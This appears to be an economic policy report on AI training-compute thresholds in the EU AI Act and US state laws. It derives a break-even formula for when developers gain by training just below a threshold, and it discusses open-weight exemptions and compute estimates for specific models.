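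Staff may also care about caution. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked the US government for a way to control the pace of development (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). A company that appeared to shrink a model to avoid safety rules might find it harder to hire some of these people.

The frontier label also brings scrutiny, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid it in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April, it did not publish its usual system card. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The description was fair in terms of capability. GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, about four points below OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released earlier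 that year. But it was still a notable release, since OpenAI said the model beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

Reports that OpenAI also described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model are less well supported. Even if it did, OpenAI still published a safety report. The *GPT-4.5 system card* calls the model a "research preview" and finds no significant increase in risk over existing models.

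In both cases, OpenAI was deciding how to apply its own voluntary practice, not responding to a legal threshold. The EU's duties for these models didn't begin until August 2025, and the consequence of leaving out the GPT-4.1 report was critical press coverage. Under a compute threshold, the company no longer makes that decision. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 would treat a new model of that size as a frontier model whatever its developer called it. To avoid the legal label, the developer would have to train a smaller model, which would sacrifice far more than describing the model differently.

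### What companies' positions on the laws reveal

Large companies may welcome rules that cost smaller rivals a greater share of their sales. Complying with the EU's rules for a first model above 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $1 million in staff and testing. That is about 1% of yearly sales for a company earning $100 million a year, and about 0.002% for one earning $1 billion a week. If the cost keeps a few small competitors below the threshold, the large company may gain more from weaker competition than it spends on compliance.

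This argument fits the EU better than the American state laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Even if the audit required by Illinois's SB 315 cost $250,000, that would be less than 0.05% of such a company's revenue, too little to hold back a competitor. A large company that supports one of these laws is mostly supporting duties for itself and its largest rivals.

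Companies' positions on the EU Code don't follow size either. CSET noted in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had said it would not sign. If the largest companies backed regulation mainly to burden smaller ones, we would expect Meta to support the Code and Mistral to oppose it.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't show that crossing the threshold is expensive. The Code is voluntary, and companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company what CSET calls a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it is meeting its obligations. Meta's decision therefore suggests only that it preferred to prove compliance another way. Refusing could even cost it more, if it has to answer more questions from the Commission.

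Support for a law is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed it. The company was already publishing a safety framework and system cards, so the law required little that it wasn't already doing. Its endorsement is evidence that the law was a small burden for Anthropic, but not that it would be a small burden for a company without a safety team.

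A company can also support a burdensome law if its rivals have to comply too. In Bores's example of companies cutting their safety tests to keep up with each other, each might prefer a rule requiring six months of testing to a race in which nobody tests for more than three, even though the rule would delay every launch by three months compared with the race. A company that supported the rule would be comparing it with unregulated competition, whereas a developer deciding whether to train under a threshold knows that its rivals' duties will be the same whichever side it chooses.

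Companies also have political reasons to endorse a law. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, a company that expected California to try again could sensibly support the milder SB 53 in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. A company also improves its reputation by supporting a law publicly, and it gives up little by doing so, particularly when the law is likely to pass anyway.

When Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the freedom to publish what they find. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Constantin points out that the EU AI Act had already required much of this from providers of systemic-risk models since August 2025, although Amodei's post didn't mention Europe. Where the commitments overlap with the Act, they add no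 burden for a model Anthropic sells in Europe. The Act doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company, so that commitment is new and adds a burden.

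## Calculating which developers gain by stopping short

The cost of crossing a threshold ranges from about $1 million, for a first-time developer's staff and testing, to $200 million, for a large company whose launch slips by four weeks. A developer can use a short formula to compare that cost with what it would lose by training a smaller model. The formula below was derived for this report, not taken from published work, and its assumptions are simple enough to check.

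### The break-even formula

Suppose that the money a model earns rises with the logarithm of its training compute, as capability roughly does, while the bill for compute rises in proportion. For a run of C operations:

profit = A × ln(C) − k × C

Here k is the price of one operation, A measures how much the developer earns from extra capability, and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount of money. One more operation earns A/C and costs k. The developer keeps adding compute until the two are equal, so its preferred run is C = A/k.

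Let T be the threshold and r the ratio of the preferred run to the threshold, so that the preferred run is rT and A = krT. Outsiders rarely know what a company earns from a better model, but this equation lets them infer it from the size of the run the company wants.

A developer that stops at T earns krT × ln(r) less and saves k(rT − T) in compute. Its net loss is

loss = kT × (r ln r − r + 1)

A developer gains by stopping short only if F, the cost of crossing the threshold, exceeds this loss. The quantity kT is the cost of renting compute for a training run at the threshold, which Heim and Koessler estimate at $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

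A developer that wants to train with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about $4.3 million in earnings by stopping at the EU threshold of 10^25, but save $3.5 million in compute, for a net loss of about $760,000. If crossing the threshold costs $1 million, the developer is better off stopping. A developer that wants 2 × 10^25 FLOP would lose $9.7 million in earnings by stopping and save $7 million in compute. Its net loss of $2.7 million is more than the cost of crossing, so it is better off crossing.

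When r is close to 1, the loss is roughly kT × (r − 1)² ÷ 2. Because the loss grows with the square of the overshoot, it is almost zero for small cuts but becomes very large for big ones. A developer 20% over the threshold loses about four times as much by stopping as one 10% over.

### Results at both thresholds

Heim and Koessler base their figures on a low H100 price of $1.80 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts its H100 index at $2.82, close to the $2.74 for completed rentals that EconoTimes reported in October. At $2.82, a training run costs about $11 million at the 10^25 threshold and $110 million at 10^26.

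| Preferred run ÷ threshold | Loss at 10^25, kT = $7m | Loss at 10^25, kT = $11m | Loss at 10^26, kT = $70m | Loss at 10^26, kT = $110m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $34,000 | $53,000 | $340,000 | $530,000 |
| 1.5 | $760,000 | $1.2m | $7.6m | $12m |
| 2 | $2.7m | $4.2m | $27m | $42m |
| 5 | $28m | $45m | $283m | $445m |
| 10 | $98m | $154m | $980m | $1.5bn |
| 50 | $1.0bn | $1.6bn | $10bn | $16bn |

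The break-even ratio is the value of r at which the loss equals the crossing cost.

| Crossing cost | 10^25, kT = $7m | 10^25, kT = $11m | 10^26, kT = $70m | 10^26, kT = $110m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| $20m | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| $200m | 15.7 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

If crossing a threshold costs $1 million, only developers that want to use up to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^25 at the newer rental prices, have a reason to stop at the EU threshold. The American threshold affects an even narrower range, because a run there costs ten times as much and $1 million is small by comparison.

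More expensive compute makes stopping short less attractive, because a company that still wants a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when compute costs more must expect to earn more from it, and so would lose more by stopping short.

The $200 million row applies to few real cases because it assumes a company with very large sales and a four-week delay caused by the law alone. No current state law delays a launch in that way, so at 10^26 the row fits the stricter bills that California and New York dropped. The $20 million row represents a one-in-ten chance of the same delay.

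For the largest runs, the result hardly depends on these details. A developer that wants 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of xAI's Grok 4, would lose $1.0 billion by staying under the EU threshold, or $1.6 billion at the newer rents. A company whose new model adds $50 million a week in sales would lose the same $1.6 billion from a 32-week delay. That is also slightly more than the maximum EU fine for a company with $1 billion a week in turnover. Staying under the American threshold would lose the same developer between $283 million and $445 million, while the duties it avoided would cost about $1 million.

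Compute prices vary a good deal around $2.82. SemiAnalysis listed one-year H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April, while the cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 on demand since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). With a $1 million crossing cost, the break-even ratio at the EU threshold falls from 1.53 at $2.10 an hour to 1.36 at $4.50.

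Rents may now be falling. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) puts the rent for Nvidia's newer B300 chip at $7.19 an hour, down 7% since the end of October but well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. If rents fell to $1.80 an hour, the break-even ratio would be 1.58.

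### Where the assumptions matter

The tests below use the newer rent of $11 million for a 10^25 run and a crossing cost of $1 million, which give a break-even ratio of 1.46.

The first assumption to question is that earnings rise with the logarithm of compute. Customers on OpenRouter pay about 3.9% more for each extra point of capability, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. If earnings follow price, ten times the compute multiplies them by about 1.6, so earnings rise with compute to the power of 0.2. Replacing the logarithm with this curve moves the break-even ratio only from 1.46 to 1.52, because any smooth curve is nearly flat close to its peak. The shape matters more far from the threshold. At 50 times the threshold, the loss falls from $1.6 billion to about $950 million, still far above any plausible crossing cost.

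**What happens to the unused compute** matters more. The formula assumes that a developer gets its money back for every operation it doesn't use, which is reasonable for a company that can use the chips for something else. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller AI laboratories mostly rent on contracts of one to three years, so stopping a run early doesn't reduce their bill. It also mentions renters who sublet part of their clusters. Subletting is easy when chips are scarce but gets harder as supply builds up.

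If the leftover machine time is worth nothing, a developer that stops short loses the earnings from further training and saves no money. A developer that wants 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then lose $2.4 million by stopping short, compared with about $200,000 if it can reuse or sublet the machines. The break-even ratio falls to 1.09.

A prize for being first has a similar effect. For the large company in the earlier examples, a typical seven-week lead is worth $350 million in sales, or about $175 million in profit. If stopping short makes the company one percentage point more likely to miss first place, it loses $1.75 million on average, which is more than the $1 million cost of crossing. The formula already includes part of this prize, because a company racing for first place also wants a larger run. It omits only the sudden drop in sales when a rival takes the lead. Few companies compete for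 first place with runs near 10^25, so the prize mostly affects decisions at the American threshold.

#### Compute that the law doesn't count

A developer under a threshold can spend what it saves on work outside the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists work that a narrow count would leave out: building data sets, training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one, and running several versions before choosing the best. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million, excluding the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as V3's teacher. The paper argues that regulators should count all of this work. The EU counts private synthetic data, but not failed experiments or the teacher.

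The formula can include such substitutes. Suppose an uncounted operation is worth half as much to the final model as a counted one. A developer that would use it only because of the threshold finds it worthwhile once r is above 2, and its loss then becomes

loss = kT × (r ln 2 − 1)

| Preferred run ÷ EU threshold | Loss without substitutes | Loss with half-value substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.2m | $1.2m |
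| 5 | $45m | $27m |
| 50 | $1.6bn | $370m |

Substitutes make no difference to the developers most likely to stop short, because a developer slightly over the threshold is better off accepting a slightly weaker model than buying second-rate compute. But they greatly reduce the loss from stopping short for developers far above the threshold. If crossing the threshold costs $200 million, substitutes raise the break-even ratio from 11.7 to about 28.

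Half is only an illustration, and it is probably generous for large gaps. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the compute. But they expect that such methods won't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, partly because some work better on larger models. A company that deliberately moves work outside the compute count is also restructuring that work, not just stopping short. Under the state laws, a company that trains a teacher model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if the model it trains from that teacher is below the threshold.

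#### Crossing costs that grow with revenue

For a company with $1 billion a week in sales, the EU crossing cost F rises from $1 million to about $37 million after adding $20 million for a possible delay and $15.6 million for a one-point rise in the yearly chance of a maximum fine. This raises the break-even ratio to 4.5. Such a company would have a reason to shrink a planned run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under the threshold, but a company that size usually wants much larger runs for its main models. It might still want to stop short with a secondary model, such as a cheap one for simple tasks. However, a delay to that model would cost less, which would lower the ratio again.

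F could also grow with the budget of the project. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite an estimate that the AI Act adds as much as 17% to the development costs of the AI projects it covers. If crossing costs a fixed share s of the compute bill for the preferred run, the break-even condition is

ln r + 1/r = 1 + s

The ratio doesn't depend on the price of compute or the size of the threshold, so it is the same for the EU and California thresholds. It is 1.9 for a share of 17% and 1.6 for a share of 10%. The 17% estimate covers AI projects in general. The itemised estimate for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was about 10% of the cost of renting compute for the run, and that share falls as runs get larger.

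#### Designation and a moving threshold

The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of that, stopping short saves only $500,000 on average, and the break-even ratio falls from 1.46 to 1.32. The chance is probably much lower for a second-rank model and higher for an unusually efficient one. It is also higher for a developer that has made good use of uncounted compute, since the Commission considers what the model can do.

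Raising the threshold would also reduce the benefit of stopping short. Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, which would oblige the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold as the frontier advances. If it did so six months after a developer had trimmed its model, the developer would have given up capability to avoid only six months of duties. Developers that expect a higher threshold soon therefore have less reason to shrink a model and may prefer to postpone the run.

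#### A margin for error

The calculation so far assumes that every developer stops exactly at the threshold. A developer that leaves room for a 30% error in its compute estimate would aim for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which increases its loss and lowers the break-even ratio to 1.17. A developer that wants to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, already under the threshold, would also have to trim its run to keep this margin, at a cost of about $120,000.

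A developer that trains on its own machines probably doesn't need that much room. Heim and Koessler note that companies plan large runs carefully because so much money depends on them. With a margin of 5%, the ratio is 1.40. A developer that buys outputs from another company's closed model has less certainty. Casper and colleagues point out that it often can't know how much compute the provider used, and they would allow a reasonable estimate with an itemised report explaining it.

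Leaving a 30% margin below the 10^26 threshold would cost $3.5 million even for a company whose preferred run is exactly that size. That is more than the company would save by avoiding duties that cost $1 million, so stopping short of the American threshold makes sense only for a company that can count its operations closely.

### Developers near the thresholds

Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and that makes economic sense for the firm. One type is keeping a product in a category with lighter rules. They cite Chrysler, which in 2001 designed a small vehicle to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car under American environmental rules. When their paper appeared, they had found little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act.

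A model held to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would fit the same type, at least if the developer had wanted to use 1.1 × 10^25, because the public then gets almost the same model without the safety duties. It fits less well if the developer had wanted to use ten times as much, because the law is partly meant to lead developers to train much weaker models.

#### Second-rank developers

Developers that train large general-purpose models without leading the field are the most likely to gain. Such a company may want to train with more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, was the only model in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding that amount. The duties had not yet begun, so the company had no reason to stop short.

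A second-rank developer is also not at risk of losing first place, and the cost of crossing the threshold may be high relative to its budget. If it had to build a safety team almost from scratch and spent $4 million in its first year above the threshold, its break-even ratio would be about 2. It would then gain by stopping short of the threshold whenever its preferred run was between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

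Few developers will be in that range at any one time. If developers' preferred runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, about one in ten would fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25, and about one in eighteen would fall in the narrower range implied by a $1 million crossing cost. How long a developer stays in the range depends on how fast its runs grow. If they grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs do, the developer goes from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 in about five months and might never plan a model there. If they grow by 50% a year, the same increase takes about 20 months, and the developer could face the choice with two models in a row.

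Once a developer has crossed the threshold, its next EU model costs less. The two evaluations that recur for each model cost about €620,000, which gives a ratio of 1.37.

#### Specialised and national models

Most specialised scientific models are far below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biological tasks such as predicting protein structures generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The specialised models relevant to this question are large language models for fields like programming or law, or for one country's languages.

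Developers have more reason to stop short than the general formula suggests if their customers stop noticing improvements beyond some level. A company that sells translation, for instance, may want to use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP only because a larger run makes its model slightly better at everything. Stopping at 10^25 would cost it a little over $450,000 at the newer rents, and perhaps less if its customers don't pay for the extra ability.

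A national model may be different, depending on who pays for the compute. Suppose a government gives a developer a fixed allocation of time on a public supercomputer, and the developer loses any hours it doesn't use for that model. Stopping early saves nothing, so the break-even ratio is the 1.09 found above for compute with no other use. The developer would use nearly all its allocation, even if that took the model slightly over the threshold. It may also find it awkward to take public money and then shrink the model to avoid regulation. If the government can give the unused hours to another project, the usual calculation applies.

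#### Companies that have never crossed 10^26

Under the state laws, a company with more than $500 million in revenue saves the most by never crossing 10^26. Its first crossing would trigger company-wide duties that cost about $1 million a year, by the highest available estimates.

Suppose the company's preferred run is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Stopping short would cost $530,000 and save the $1 million, a gain of about half a million dollars. If its preferred run grows by 50% the next year, to 1.65 × 10^26, stopping short again would cost $19 million. The company would therefore cross the threshold in the second year, having delayed the duties by a year. It would stay below the threshold for longer only if its preferred run hardly grew.

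For a company that has already crossed the 10^26 threshold, another model above it may add only a few days of paperwork. If that paperwork costs $20,000, the break-even ratio is 1.02, so the law would change the size of a training run only if the company wanted one no more than 2% above the threshold.

#### Firms that modify other companies' models

The EU has a second compute threshold, for firms that train someone else's model further. As a rule of thumb under the Commission's guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider itself when it adds more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the threshold for the original model's class, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A firm that adds less than this normally takes on no duties as a model provider, even if the original model is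 in the systemic-risk class.

Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million to rent at the newer price. A firm that wanted to add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could stop just under the one-third guide.

It would lose less by doing so than a developer starting from scratch, because the original compute stays in the model either way. If each added operation is worth as much as an original one, and T now stands for the one-third guide, the loss is

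loss = kT × ((3 + r) × ln((3 + r) ÷ 4) − (r − 1))

In the Llama example, r is 1.5 and the loss is about $420,000. A developer training a new model with the same overshoot and compute bill would lose $1.5 million. With a crossing cost of $1 million, the break-even ratio is 1.78 for the modifier and 1.40 for the developer training a new model. The modifier's crossing cost may be lower, though, if it can build on safety tests the original developer has published.

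Few firms have come near the one-third guide, because ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than a third of the main run's compute. Reinforcement learning could change that. In the experiments with very small models, it worked best at 20% to 28% of total compute, which equals 25% to 39% of the compute used before it, a range that includes one third. A firm that gives an existing model the most effective amount of reinforcement learning could therefore end up just over the guide. At the top of that range, it could get back under by cutting its own training by about a seventh.

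The guide sets a much lower limit for firms that start from a small model. A firm that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a general-purpose provider after adding 10^24, although it is still far below the systemic-risk threshold and takes on only the lighter duties. Casper and colleagues would instead count only the compute a developer adds, ignoring the compute used to train free open models, since anyone can already use them. They would still count the compute behind a company's own recent releases, so that it couldn't publish a half-trained model, download it again and start the count from zero.

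## Judging the case of open-weight release

Open-weight release means publishing a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have done this. Above the EU threshold, a developer that publishes its weights has different costs from one that sells access to a model on its own servers. It also earns less direct revenue from a better model, so it prefers a smaller training run.

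### The open-source exemption

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from supplying information to firms that build on the models. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), such providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there either. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

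The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. An open developer that crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore takes on documentation duties that a closed developer has whether or not it crosses. For the open developer, these duties are part of the added burden of crossing.

The exemption for open-weight models adds little to the incentive to train just under the threshold. The Future Society puts the cost of documenting one model at no more than €30,000, compared with about $1 million for crossing the threshold. If the compute for a run at the threshold rents for $11 million, adding the documentation cost leaves the break-even ratio at 1.46. Even if the whole exemption, including the representative requirement, were worth $200,000, the ratio would rise only to 1.5.

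Many models that people call open have no exemption to lose. The guidelines require a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to ask for permission. A qualifying licence can include proportionate safety restrictions. The developer also can't make money from access, for example by offering the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, though it can sell optional support.

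*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama and Mistral Large as examples of open-weight models with commercial restrictions. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, and Mistral released Large 2 under a licence for research and non-commercial use. By the Commission's test, neither model would qualify for the exemption at any size, so neither developer would lose it by crossing 10^25.

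### Duties after publication

Security could be the most expensive duty above the threshold, but open developers avoid most of it. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) requires a developer to protect a model only until its weights are public. An open developer would need the 25 security engineers from the earlier example during training and final testing, but not for the years a closed model stays on sale.

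The Code also exempts any model, open or closed, from the security duty if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. A second-rank developer's model just above 10^25 FLOP would often qualify, so crossing the threshold would probably cost the developer closer to the $1 million for staff and testing than to an estimate that includes a security team.

Safety measures are harder for an open developer. Under the Code, it must judge before release that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for people getting around safeguards. A closed developer can filter requests and answers, suspend accounts and tighten its rules after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

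The Code requires safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks for the way the developer distributes the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more likely to remain effective after the weights are published. But the developer has to do this before training, so if the final tests reveal a problem, it may have to train the model again.

An open developer also can't undo a release. The Code's remedies for unacceptable risks include withdrawing or recalling a model, but the developer can delete only the official download, not the copies people already have. It therefore needs to be more confident before publishing than a closed developer does before launching.

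A developer can reduce this risk by selling access first and publishing the weights later, which the Code lists as a possible safety measure. xAI did something similar with Grok-2, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. xAI published the weights in August 2025, about a year after launch. A developer that can do this doesn't have to choose between a smaller model and an immediate open release.

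Tracking incidents is difficult without records of how people use the model. The Code suggests some methods that don't need such records, such as bug bounties, reporting forms, and watching software repositories and known malware. These may cost no more than a closed developer's monitoring, but they will miss more incidents, so the open-weight developer has less evidence to show the Commission that it kept track of them.

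An open-weight developer may find it easier to give outside evaluators access, because the Code accepts a public download as one way to do this. But evaluators also need the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not want to publish.

Suppose an open release is worth $10 million to a developer, and crossing the threshold creates a one-in-ten chance that the developer can't justify publishing the weights. That adds an average of $1 million to the cost of crossing and raises the break-even ratio from 1.46 to 1.66. The chance should be higher for a model near the frontier than for one weaker than models already available to download. It doesn't include cases in which the developer would have withheld a dangerous model anyway.

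#### Leaving out the EU

An open-weight developer outside Europe can also avoid the duties by keeping its model off the EU market. According to the Commission's guidelines, it has to clearly and unequivocally exclude distribution and use there, including in other firms' products. If another firm still builds the model into a product for the EU, that firm becomes the provider.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. But it still allows Europeans to use products that contain those models, so it may not meet the Commission's test.

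A closed developer that excludes the EU loses its European sales. An open developer that earns nothing from downloads loses mainly reputation and some outside contributions. If Europe is worth less than $1 million to it, it can train the model it wants and exclude the EU. This option caps the cost of crossing the threshold at what Europe is worth to the developer, which is probably little for many American and Chinese open developers and a lot for a European company like Mistral.

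A developer that wants to stay in Europe can contest the classification. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to consider raising it or to set up a fast and reliable way to contest the classification. Either change would reduce the benefit of training just under the threshold, particularly for open developers behind the frontier.

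### How much an open developer earns from capability

In the break-even formula, the size of a developer's preferred run is proportional to A, which measures how much the developer earns from extra capability. An open developer usually has a lower A because other companies can host its model without paying it. If publishing the weights cuts A to a fifth, the preferred run shrinks to a fifth of its size.

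Demirer and colleagues found that open models sell for about 87% less than equally capable closed ones. As a rough example, if a developer's earnings from capability fell by the same proportion, a company that would use 10^26 FLOP for a closed model would want 1.3 × 10^25 for an open one. Stopping at the EU threshold would lose the company $154 million with a closed model, but only about $450,000 with an open one. Since crossing the threshold costs $1 million, the company would do better to stop short if it released the model openly.

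But openness changes which companies fall in the range where stopping short of the threshold is worthwhile. The range itself still runs from 10^25 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a closed model would want only about 4 × 10^24 for an open one, so the threshold would no longer affect it.

The 87% figure is also a poor measure of what open developers gain. It comes from comparing the prices that hosts charge, and many hosts have no connection to the developer. A company like Meta can use its own model in products that earn money in other ways, and it keeps that benefit after publishing the weights. Its preferred training run may therefore be nearly as large as a closed developer's.

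### A model of the choice to publish

Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study how rules on openness affect this choice. Their game has two players, a "generalist" that develops a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that fine-tunes it for a particular use. After a regulator sets the rules, the players bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (withheld) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions), and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

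The generalist's payoff is

payoff = (ε × ω + δ × (1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ × ω − c × α₁ × (1 − ω) − p

The last term, p, is the regulatory cost, which the generalist pays only if the model is less open than the regulator's standard, θ. The other symbols are:

- ω, the openness it chooses
- α₀ and α₁, the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it
- δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model
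- ε, the reputation it gains from an open one
- c, the cost of running the model

More openness makes improvements cheaper for the specialist but leaves it with more of the running costs. For the generalist, more openness lowers running costs but also reduces revenue and raises the cost of documenting the release and managing its risks.

The indifference curve shows the combinations of p and θ at which the generalist does equally well by keeping the model closed or by making it just open enough to comply:

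p = θ × ((δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀)

If the regulatory cost is lower than this, the generalist keeps the model closed. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.05 and θ is 0.6, and ignore the specialist's improvements. A model with a performance of 1 stays closed unless p exceeds 0.81. With a performance of 5, p must exceed 4.05. A regulator therefore has to impose a higher cost on closed developers to make opening a better model worthwhile.

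The equation uses the same α₁ for an open and a closed model, although the specialist improves an open model more. The resulting error is large for weak models. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a model with an initial performance of 0.1 reaches about 0.27 if the generalist opens it. The equation gives a break-even p of about 0.195, yet the generalist opens the model at a p of 0.05. Using the correct performance for each choice lowers the break-even to about 0.035. For the model with a performance of 5, the error is only a few per cent because the specialist's improvement is relatively small.

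The EU's exemption is probably too small to persuade the developer of a strong model to publish its weights. It removes the need to prepare some documents and appoint a representative, while publishing can cost the developer most of its sales. Above 10^25 FLOP, open and closed models have the same documentation duties, so the law gives no extra reason to publish. Qiu and colleagues leave this second threshold out of their game, where the exemption is available at every level of performance.

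Their game also can't show whether a developer would stop short of a compute threshold, because the generalist has already built its model when the game begins. If the generalist could choose its initial performance, a fully open one would want the weakest model possible. It earns ε × α₁ − α₀, and ε is at most 1, so it never gains from starting with a better model and usually loses. But companies have spent millions of dollars on large models and given them away, so they must gain something that the game omits, such as better products of their own or weaker rivals.

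Qiu and colleagues mention that firms may aim for a regulatory threshold even when the penalty for missing it is minimal, because the number becomes a reference point. If that also happens with compute, some developers might stop just under 10^25 FLOP even though they have little reason to under the break-even formula.

### Why open models are the size they are

Open models were trained with less compute than the leading closed ones long before the EU's duties began. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as of April 2024, 38 of which anyone could download. Of those 38, 86% used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest downloadable model, Falcon 180B, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much as GPT-4. The fact that an open model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is therefore weak evidence that its developer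 was avoiding the EU's threshold.

The table uses estimates from Epoch AI and from Rahman and colleagues where available. The other estimates come from applying the Commission's formulas to figures the developers published.

| Open-weight model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180% |
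| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

The three models above the threshold all came out more than a year before the duties applied, and the two released after that date are below it. We would expect this pattern if developers were limiting compute to stay below the threshold, but a selected sample of eight models isn't enough to establish that they were, and the individual cases mostly suggest other explanations.

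#### Llama 3.1 405B

The training compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is among the most reliable. Meta reported training 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the Commission's shortcut, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Meta had the money and chips for the run, and the threshold didn't deter it.

The early release date only postponed the duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they don't have to retrain those models where that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Even if the duties had applied at once, Meta would have had little reason to stay under the EU threshold. If 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was its preferred run, doing so would have cost it about $25 million at the newer rents. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed a larger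 Meta model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as still in training, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

#### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after the EU duties began. Its model card reports that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The Commission's guidelines rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, so at half speed the total is

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

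Even at full rated speed, the total would be only 7.5 × 10^24. An H100 is rated about twice as fast for 8-bit arithmetic, which counts the same under the guidelines, but at half that speed the total would also be 7.5 × 10^24.

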